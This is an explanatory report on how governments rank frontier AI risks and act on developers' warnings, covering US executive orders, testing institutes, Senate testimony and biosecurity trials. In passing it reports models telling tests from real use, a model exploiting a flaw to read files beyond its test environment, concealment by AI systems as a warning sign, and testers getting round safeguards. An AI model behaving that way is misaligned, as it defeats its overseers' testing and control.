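# How governments rank the risks of frontier AI and respond to warnings from its developers

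## What counts as a warning, and what must happen before a government acts on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems people build on them. A general-purpose model can write prose, program a computer and answer questions about biology, whereas older AI did only one job. A few companies build the leading models, and most of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. Since 2023 they and their staff have warned governments, sometimes in alarming terms, that frontier AI could do serious harm. Some warnings led governments to issue emergency guidance within days, while others led to no action.

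Because the frontier moves, a legal definition of it needs a measurable threshold, and the United States chose one based on hacking ability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reserves the term "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models those are. A model that excelled at virology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

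### The dangers, and what it means to rank them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest thing to a list of AI dangers that many governments share. Over 100 experts helped to produce it, including nominees of a group of more than 30 countries and international organizations. Two of the dangers it describes are forms of misuse, in which people use a model to cause serious harm. In cyber misuse, a model finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In biological and chemical misuse, a model supplies knowledge that would-be weapon makers lack, including expert-level laboratory instructions.

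Loss of control can occur without anyone intending harm. An AI system acts against its operators' intentions, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence predates December 2025. FedScoop reported that by summer 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, was citing "the loss of control at OpenAI" as a reason to strengthen federal testing. Wider harms arise from ordinary use on a large scale: lost jobs, surveillance, and reliance on AI that weakens people's own judgment.

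Lists like this are similar across countries. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the safety framework of TC260, a Chinese standards committee, covers both weapons misuse and loss of control. Rankings differ more. A government ranks risks by how it divides attention, staff, money and legal power among them, so a minister who calls a danger grave without moving any of these has not ranked it. The US order contains no ranked list, but its provisions imply a ranking. For cyber misuse, it provides a classified benchmark, a named decision-maker, directives to federal agencies and a clearinghouse for software flaws, but it provides none of these for biological misuse or loss of control.

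Scientists also rank risks. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from frontier AI, where they thought the evidence was thinnest and policymakers had the most difficulty. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves an official who worries mainly about surveillance with less to cite.

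### Five kinds of warning

A developer warning is a statement by an AI company or its staff that its own or similar systems pose a serious danger. It can take five forms.

1. A private disclosure of a finding. The company goes to officials before the public knows, as with the encryption disclosures of December 2026. Officials gain time to prepare, while outside experts have nothing to examine.
2. A published assessment with a restricted release. The company publishes what its tests found and lets only selected customers use the model. It gives up sales by doing so, which makes the claim easier to believe.
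3. An incident report: a notice to a public authority that a system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or has escaped its limits. This is the only kind that always concerns something that has already happened.
4. A public call for regulation by executives. Such calls often rest on forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026.
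5. A resignation or disclosure by staff. The person speaking may sacrifice a career, and may also be unable to publish the evidence. A resignation at Anthropic was among the extinction warnings of autumn 2026.

Officials have a decent reason to be wary of all but the last. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises it as powerful, and a warning can lead to rules that a rich company can afford but that may put a poorer rival out of business. The warning may still be true, so officials want to know what the company gave up by issuing it and whether anyone without a stake in the product has seen the same thing.

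### One warning, five steps

A government acts on a warning only if five conditions hold. An office receives the warning, someone is able to check it, an office with authority is responsible for the problem, leaders rank the problem above competing goals, and the government has a usable legal or practical way to respond.

In an invented case, an American developer is five weeks from launching a model when its testers find that the model gives people with no laboratory training real help toward growing a dangerous virus. The testers want to delay the launch. Management is unsure, and a rival plans to launch its own model in the same month. The company's head of safety decides to tell the US government.

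*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which worried employees could have alerted the government but did not know whom to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. It proposes a hotline whose staff understand both AI and national security, and regular government interviews with employees of the leading companies. In 2026, the obvious office to call is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements. By late October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its director, Chris Fall, quit in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, it still had no permanent leader, and ABC News described the office as "tiny" (ABC News,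 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). A head of safety who calls may reach the right person on the first try, or may have to leave a message with an acting official who is not sure what he is allowed to do with it.

Once a government receives a warning, someone has to check whether it is true, and findings of this type are seldom conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such a finding is hard for an official to act on when a decision is due within days. To reach a firmer conclusion, outside testers need access to the model, biologists and a standard way to measure the risk. An early measure for chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risk of models in chemical applications that the company Scale AI worked on with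 CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Money is the bigger obstacle. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it needed at least $84 million a year for the readiness tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists put the budget at roughly a tenth of that of CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both groups were arguing for more spending, so the estimate of need may be somewhat high, but the gap with Britain is hard to dispute. Even a well-funded tester would face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap": results before release do not reliably predict real-world risk, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In the hypothetical case,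 the check fails if the answer arrives in week seven or if the government can only reread the company's own results. The second failure is close to normal practice, because safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on vendors that companies choose, as the Federation of American Scientists argued in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

Even if CAISI's testers confirm the finding in time, they cannot order anyone to act, so another official must take responsibility for the response. If the finding were about a model's hacking ability, the executive order would give that responsibility to the NSA director. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini noted that this arrangement puts the review of models inside a classified defense process and leaves out any civilian regulator. If the finding is about a virus, the order names nobody. Health officials, Homeland Security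 and Commerce could each claim the case, or could just as easily assume that another department has it. The White House adds to the confusion. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described senior officials competing for control of AI policy, with some pressing Commerce to help Anthropic reopen access to its models while another pushed for terms friendlier to industry. CAISI's staff, who belong to Commerce, were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026).

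Once the case has an owner, it goes to the president's advisers, who weigh it against other priorities. The executive order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation," so a proposal to delay a launch starts at a disadvantage. In a plausible scenario from Wasil and colleagues, officials have heard of AI systems that improve so fast that people lose control of them. They don't dismiss the idea, but they rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons. Reasonable officials can therefore still fail to act on a warning. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to the harm. The advisers in our case have only two of their original five weeks left, and careful scientists would still hedge the finding.

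Finally, if the advisers agree that the launch should wait, they need a way to delay it. Licensing, a rule that nobody may build or release a model without prior government approval, would let them do so, but the order expressly creates no such requirement. It offers a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The White House finalized that framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A virology model need not be a covered model, either. The advisers would therefore have to call the chief executive and ask for a delay. That may well work, since few companies want to annoy the White House, but only if the company agrees to wait.

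A cyber warning would have fared better at this last step because officials can respond to it without touching the model. They can find flaws, distribute patches, and direct federal agencies to tighten their defenses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a way to fill the gap for other warnings. Under such a regime, which requires legislation, developers would settle in advance what counts as an incident and promptly notify a government agency, which would contain the incident and then examine the affected system.

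A sound warning leads to action only if all five steps succeed, so the whole sequence matters more than any single step. If each step has an 80% chance of success and the steps are independent, the probability of action is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Making one step certain raises that only to about 41%, and if one step is impossible, improving the others doesn't help. In practice, the steps are not independent. Leaders who already rank a risk high will pay for people to check it and will write the instruments beforehand, so successes tend to occur together, as do failures.

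### What older research predicts

Political scientists were studying this problem long before frontier AI existed. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* deals with policymaking when a problem can be understood in more than one way. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize its central idea that problems, proposals and politics run as three separate streams, and that major change becomes possible when they meet in a brief "policy window." Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that this requires close attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Most windows close before anyone uses them, often because attention shifts elsewhere.

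A developer's warning contributes only to the problem stream, so Kingdon's theory predicts that the warning's timing will matter about as much as its truth, and that the response will resemble whatever proposal was ready at the time. For example, officials warned about a virus may adopt a cybersecurity plan if that is the one they have ready. The theory's weakness is that one can nearly always find a policy window after the event, so it can be tested only if someone records beforehand which proposals were ready.

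A focusing event is a sudden calamity that leads citizens and policymakers to pay more attention to a problem and often to press for solutions. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reports that most such events changed the leading issues on the agenda in their field, and that interest groups often worked afterward to expand the issue or contain it. For frontier AI, this predicts that one incident with an identifiable victim will move officials more than years of forecasts, although governments need more than attention to act. It also predicts that companies and their critics will immediately fight over what the incident meant. Warnings about job loss seem to have poor prospects, because job loss doesn't happen in a single sudden event.

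*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to build human-level AI, is more pessimistic about the effect of disasters. Each competitor compares the payoff from leading, L, with the payoff from following, F, and the tipping point is where L = F. A catastrophe would harm leader and follower by the same amount, D. Because D is on both sides of the equation, it cancels, so a limited disaster that makes everyone fear D more does not change the pressure to race. Competitors who rate their own odds above their rival's may even speed up. The result depends heavily on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. The model also allows an exception, because a disaster bad enough to make governments impose liability would change the payoffs themselves. Birkland's groups pressing for solutions would be the ones trying to get that liability imposed.

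Research on intelligence and diplomacy blames failures on the people who receive information rather than on missing information. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, found specialists agreed that prevention has no chance without early warning, but the problem named in their title is that a warning is not enough. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, attributed major failures mainly to leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He retells a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied the worriers' predictions of war each year, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

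False alarms make this worse. Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Betts reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, who had raised a false alarm in May, could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October. AI executives who attach dates to catastrophes run the same risk. Betts also notes that a warning can look false afterward because people heeded it. If safeguards have prevented the biological attacks that Amodei feared, his warning will look wrong because no attacks occurred.

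On this view, more money for CAISI would improve the checking but would not fix the main point of failure. Betts also doubted most of the usual remedies, including reorganization and official devil's advocates. Wasil and colleagues favor deciding the response in advance, in plans that name the "red lines" or "triggers" for activating them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a graded scale of warning signs that could supply those triggers. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment by the AI system and measurable harm. A government that sets its trigger at Level 4 will act after harm has been done, but if it chooses Level 2, it can expect a few false alarms before a real emergency.

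## 2023 and 2024: company leaders ask for rules, and governments build testing bodies

In the spring of 2023, no government had triggers of this kind or an office for testing frontier models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six months earlier, and most politicians were still learning what it was. That spring and summer, the heads of the leading companies came to Washington and asked for regulation. By the end of 2024, Britain and the United States each had a testing institute with early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though very little of this arrangement was legally binding.

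### What the executives told the Senate

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new licensing agency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. The agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Each model would have to pass set tests before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Outside experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

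Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for a technology so vast. Altman replied that he meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and not for the models of 2023. He thought reaching that point might take a long time. OpenAI was therefore asking for a rule that would not have restricted it that year. Asking early was reasonable because a licensing agency takes years to set up, but the request gave officials no evidence that OpenAI was sincere. By May 2025 Altman wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," and Fortune (2025) described this testimony as "worlds away" from the first.

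The senators liked the idea of an agency. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, and the law firm Pillsbury listed him, two other Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters of an agency. In Kingdon's terms, the senators had a problem and a friendly mood but no finished proposal, and the witnesses disagreed about what a bill should contain. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and worried that a new agency would slow down work on "real risks right now." Fortune (2023) reported "no immediate sign" of sweeping new rules, and Congress passed no licensing law.

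Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published the shortest and most famous warning of the period. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* put the number of signatories above 350. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It probably achieved that. But the statement contains no date, mechanism or request, so a minister who agreed with it would not have known what to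 do, and nobody can score it as a forecast.

Dario Amodei's warning to the same subcommittee on 25 July gave timeframes, so it can be checked against later events. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described bias, privacy and misinformation as risks that were already present. He placed loss of control furthest off and thought it too abstract for policymakers to approach directly. He placed the risk of large-scale misuse, above all in biology, two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the steps toward a biological weapon that are missing from Google and textbooks. The models of 2023 supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that their successors would supply all of them if developers and governments did not put safeguards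 in place.

The extrapolation multiplied three quantities. The number of chips in a training run was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of each chip doubled every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms doubled every year. At the low end that gives 2 × 1.4 × 2, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and at the high end 5 × 2 × 2, or twentyfold. Over Amodei's two to three years, total growth would be between about 32-fold and 8,000-fold. Even with a precise figure, senators would not have known how much more powerful a model had to be before it could fill in the last steps. They had to trust the biology study for that, and Anthropic described the study publicly only in broad terms and offered to explain it in private.

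Amodei also asked for more than Altman had. He wanted the law to require new models to pass safety tests before release, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, in charge. He accepted that this might substantially slow AI development, including at his own company.

### How the biological forecast looks now

Amodei's window ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and the best public experiment falls at its start. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models, with the safety filters off. The tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the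 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

On that evidence, the models of mid-2025 were far from supplying everything a novice lacked. The trial is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

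Many people read the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on that barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that some of the failures came from bad advice on steps that involve no lab work, and that the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody has published a trial of comparable size with the newer models, so how much they help a novice in the lab is unknown.

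Anthropic's own assessments moved in the direction that Amodei predicted. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against weapons work, though only as a precaution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" and that the company had launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

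The forecast about capability came roughly true near the end of its window, if one accepts the forecaster's own measurements, but the attacks did not come. MI5's director general said in October 2026 that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic had shut down five cases of worrying biological research using its models in the eight months to August, and could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

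The absence of attacks may have as much to do with how few people want to carry one out as with anything that Anthropic or a government did. Safeguards may have helped, since Amodei's forecast applied only if there were none, but they had a large gap. For eleven months from May 2025, Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of people with access at roughly 50,000. Outside vendors had vetted them, and there is no sign that any of them wanted a weapon.

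### Promises, one binding duty and two institutes

The first formal response came on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They promised to have new models tested by their own staff and by outsiders before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased models from theft. The promises on testing covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. A company that broke a promise faced embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it had deceived consumers. Amodei, whose company had just signed, told the Senate that legislation could make the tests mandatory and require models to pass them.

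President Biden partly met the company leaders' calls for rules on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on matters from fraud to discrimination. Its strongest demand on developers was that any company training a sufficiently powerful model tell the Commerce Department about the training, its measures against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defense and collect information from it. Reporting was mandatory, but companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and even a terrible test result created no further obligation.

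The order's drafters used the amount of computing in training to identify powerful models before anyone had tested them. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times the outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those as well. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about twelve days.

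The main advantage of a computing threshold is that computing is easy to count in advance, but the threshold goes out of date. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, as Amodei told the Senate, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing, well below the threshold. Still, the 2023 order's lower biological threshold gave biological risk a legal weight that it lacks in the 2026 order. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

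Two days after Biden signed, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Its main practical result was the series of scientific reports chaired by Bengio, which includes the 2026 edition. In a separate session, the leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test models before release.

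Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes in the same week. Britain turned a £100 million task force, set up earlier in 2023, into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, the agency Amodei had recommended, which had long experience of measurement but no power to regulate AI companies. Neither institute could require companies to provide a model, and Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release access, according to the report.

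At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. This went further than the July 2023 promises, which had contained nothing about stopping. But each company would choose its own threshold, measure its own model and decide whether the model had exceeded the threshold, with no penalty for judging leniently.

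On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were also voluntary. The attempt to put safety duties into law had moved to California, where the governor vetoed a bill called SB 1047 a month later.

### A pre-release test, step by step

A test starts when the developer gives the institute access, usually by letting the institute's staff send questions and tasks to a near-final model on the company's servers. Good testers also want a copy without safety training, so that they can measure what the model is able to do and how much of that the safeguards in the finished product hold back. The developer decides which versions to provide. For its 2026 models, Anthropic gave outside evaluators versions with safety training, without it, or both.

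The developer also largely decides how long the testers get. The August 2024 agreements had no publicly stated minimum testing time. In practice, testers have the days or few weeks between the end of training and the launch, and the model may still be changing during that time.

In autumn 2024, the two institutes ran their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its knowledge of biology, its hacking skills, its ability to write software and do AI research, and the strength of its safeguards. They next ran a joint test on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they compared it with. Testers report results relative to other models because no government has settled what score would make a model too dangerous to release. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the findings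 as a judgment that a model was safe.

The developer hears the results first. The institutes can share them with each other under an agreement their governments signed in April 2024, and other officials in either government may get a briefing. Everyone else gets a summary without the hazardous details. The summary for Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

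According to that summary, the American testers got around the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, partly with methods that anyone could find online. Other companies' models had the same weakness. After a bad result like this, the institute tells the company and suggests improvements, and it can also alert ministers or the White House. The company then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead as planned. An institute that presses too hard may find the company less forthcoming with its next model.

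Outside testers have gained influence since then, but not authority. Anthropic considers their findings when making launch decisions. During testing of Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a software flaw to read files beyond its test environment. Anthropic disclosed the incident and itself rated it low in severity.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Montgomery's remark about real risks was an early version of an objection that critics pressed much harder after the extinction statement. Their best argument is that agencies have a limited number of experts and ministers have limited time, so giving priority to a new danger takes attention away from others. Senator Christopher Coons had pointed out at the May hearing that existing regulators were already short of money and legal powers. Governments then built institutes to examine AI risks involving biology,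 hacking and loss of control, but no comparable new body began testing the software that screens job applicants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the related claim that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and economic harms less visible.

The critics also have a point about motive. An essay in Flux questioned why the people who profit from AI were leading the warnings about its existential risk, and suggested that warning of a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with present harms. Altman's licensing plan fits this suspicion rather well because it exempted every model then on sale, but Amodei's request for mandatory tests does not fit it well.

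The best argument on the other side is that the two sets of problems need mostly the same remedies. A regulator needs technical staff, access to models and the right to an independent check, whichever set it focuses on. Amodei proposed that the same testing regime cover bias, misinformation and privacy along with weapons. Executive Order 14110 addressed both discrimination and catastrophic misuse, and Trump revoked both parts together, which suggests that the two concerns were not mainly competing with each other. Timing also matters because a regulator can correct a biased hiring tool after complaints arrive, although the tool will already have harmed the people it turned away, but an engineered pandemic may not leave that option.

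Part of the dispute is whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. Everyone then answered questions about how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without changing concern about present harms, which worried participants more to begin with. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's summary that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over what she called "sci-fi doom."

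Even a fairly small drop in concern should have shown up in a sample of that size, so the simplest version of the distraction claim is probably wrong. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The experiments cannot show how the warnings affect officials. A survey respondent can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but an official who assigns three biologists to one project has three fewer for the rest. The participants also read only a few headlines and answered immediately, while officials hear the same warnings for years, in person, from companies that employ lobbyists. A study of officials would have to measure staff, money and meeting time before and after the spring of 2023, and compare agencies that heard the warnings with agencies that did not.

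The record of 2023 gives only rough and conflicting hints about how governments ranked AI's risks. Senators at Altman's hearing asked about election manipulation, songwriters' copyrights and how well the models serve people who don't speak English, and extinction was not the main subject. Five months later, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, but only on the most powerful models and the dangers they might pose to national security.

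## 2025: growth and competition with China move ahead of safety

The duty to report lasted less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110. The notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* list it as item (ggg).

Three days later, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), explained the decision and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The order does not contain the word "risk", and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of the Biden order. Trump told officials to find everything that agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He gave three advisers 180 days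 to write an action plan.

On inauguration day the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model, apparently at a fraction of the cost. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. This was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, except that the harm fell on shareholders and the problem it moved up the agenda was the risk of losing the AI race to China.

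### A speech in Paris and two new names

Vice President JD Vance addressed the third AI summit, in Paris, on 11 February. He said his subject was AI opportunity and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard," that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it would create jobs. He said that power plants and chip factories would win the future, rather than "hand-wringing about safety." He also advised his audience to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules. By that reasoning, the requests for such rules in 2023 were a reason to doubt the people who had made them.

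Vance was unusually frank about ranking safety below other priorities. Near the end of his remarks, he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window," but that "focus matters" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025).

More than 60 nations then signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Britain also declined, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity," according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. The refusals are weak evidence of how either government viewed frontier risk, because the statement was mostly about open, inclusive and ethical AI, and a government very worried about engineered viruses could still have declined to sign it.

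Three days after the speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a title that presents reducing risk as a means to growth. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, but not bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change," although the announcement also gave it a new team on criminal misuse.

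Britain still counted loss of control as a risk, though it ranked it a little lower and put it under a different heading. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He had also told the institute to test models wherever they came from. Computing overstated the change when it concluded that the institute was dropping "the risks of AI" in favor of cybersecurity and crime.

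The American change, in June 2025, was sharper in tone. Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff would still test models under voluntary agreements. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was writing for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and had reason to fear a worse outcome.

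He was largely right about the testing, but under the statement CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The word "demonstrable" implicitly puts loss of control last, because it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape its operators than to demonstrate that a model can break into a server. CAISI also had to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

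### What the Action Plan kept

In July, the advisers delivered the White House's plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction describes a race for "global dominance" and calls Biden's actions on AI "dangerous," but seven of the plan's 30 headed sections deal mainly with the security or reliability of AI or with its misuse. This count is crude, since a section on closing export loopholes counts as much as one on pandemics, but it suggests that the administration had not abandoned safety.

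The plan was strict on one part of biosecurity, the sale of custom DNA. Laboratories can order it from commercial suppliers, and careful suppliers check who the customer is and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. The White House wanted every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that make these checks, and wanted to enforce this rather than rely on "voluntary attestation." It also wanted suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, so that anyone rejected by one supplier could not simply order from another.

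The plan proposed a center where power companies, banks and other operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings about AI-related cyber threats. It told agencies to rewrite their emergency playbooks to cover failures of AI systems. It also gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* matched this provision to a similar one in a Biden memorandum, and Bullock (2025) listed the testing section first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

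In the plan, the White House came close to addressing loss of control. It conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and proposed a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does) and control. It said this research was needed because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. But it never named a system acting against its operators as a danger in its own right.

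The main loss was the requirement in Biden's order that developers send the government their test results, which nothing in the plan replaced. Officials could still check a warning, but they had lost their only guaranteed way of getting the evidence. The plan's provisions were also recommendations, which IFP described as a "should" and not a "shall." When models with much stronger hacking abilities arrived in the spring of 2026, IFP judged the government "largely unprepared," after more than a year of warnings.

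### What competed with safety

Competition with China is the hardest of the rival priorities to argue against, because the case for putting it first is partly about safety. If a less careful government builds the most capable systems, the argument goes, American precautions protect nobody. The White House added that dangers found in American frontier models probably show what adversaries will have soon afterward, so the leading country sees them first.

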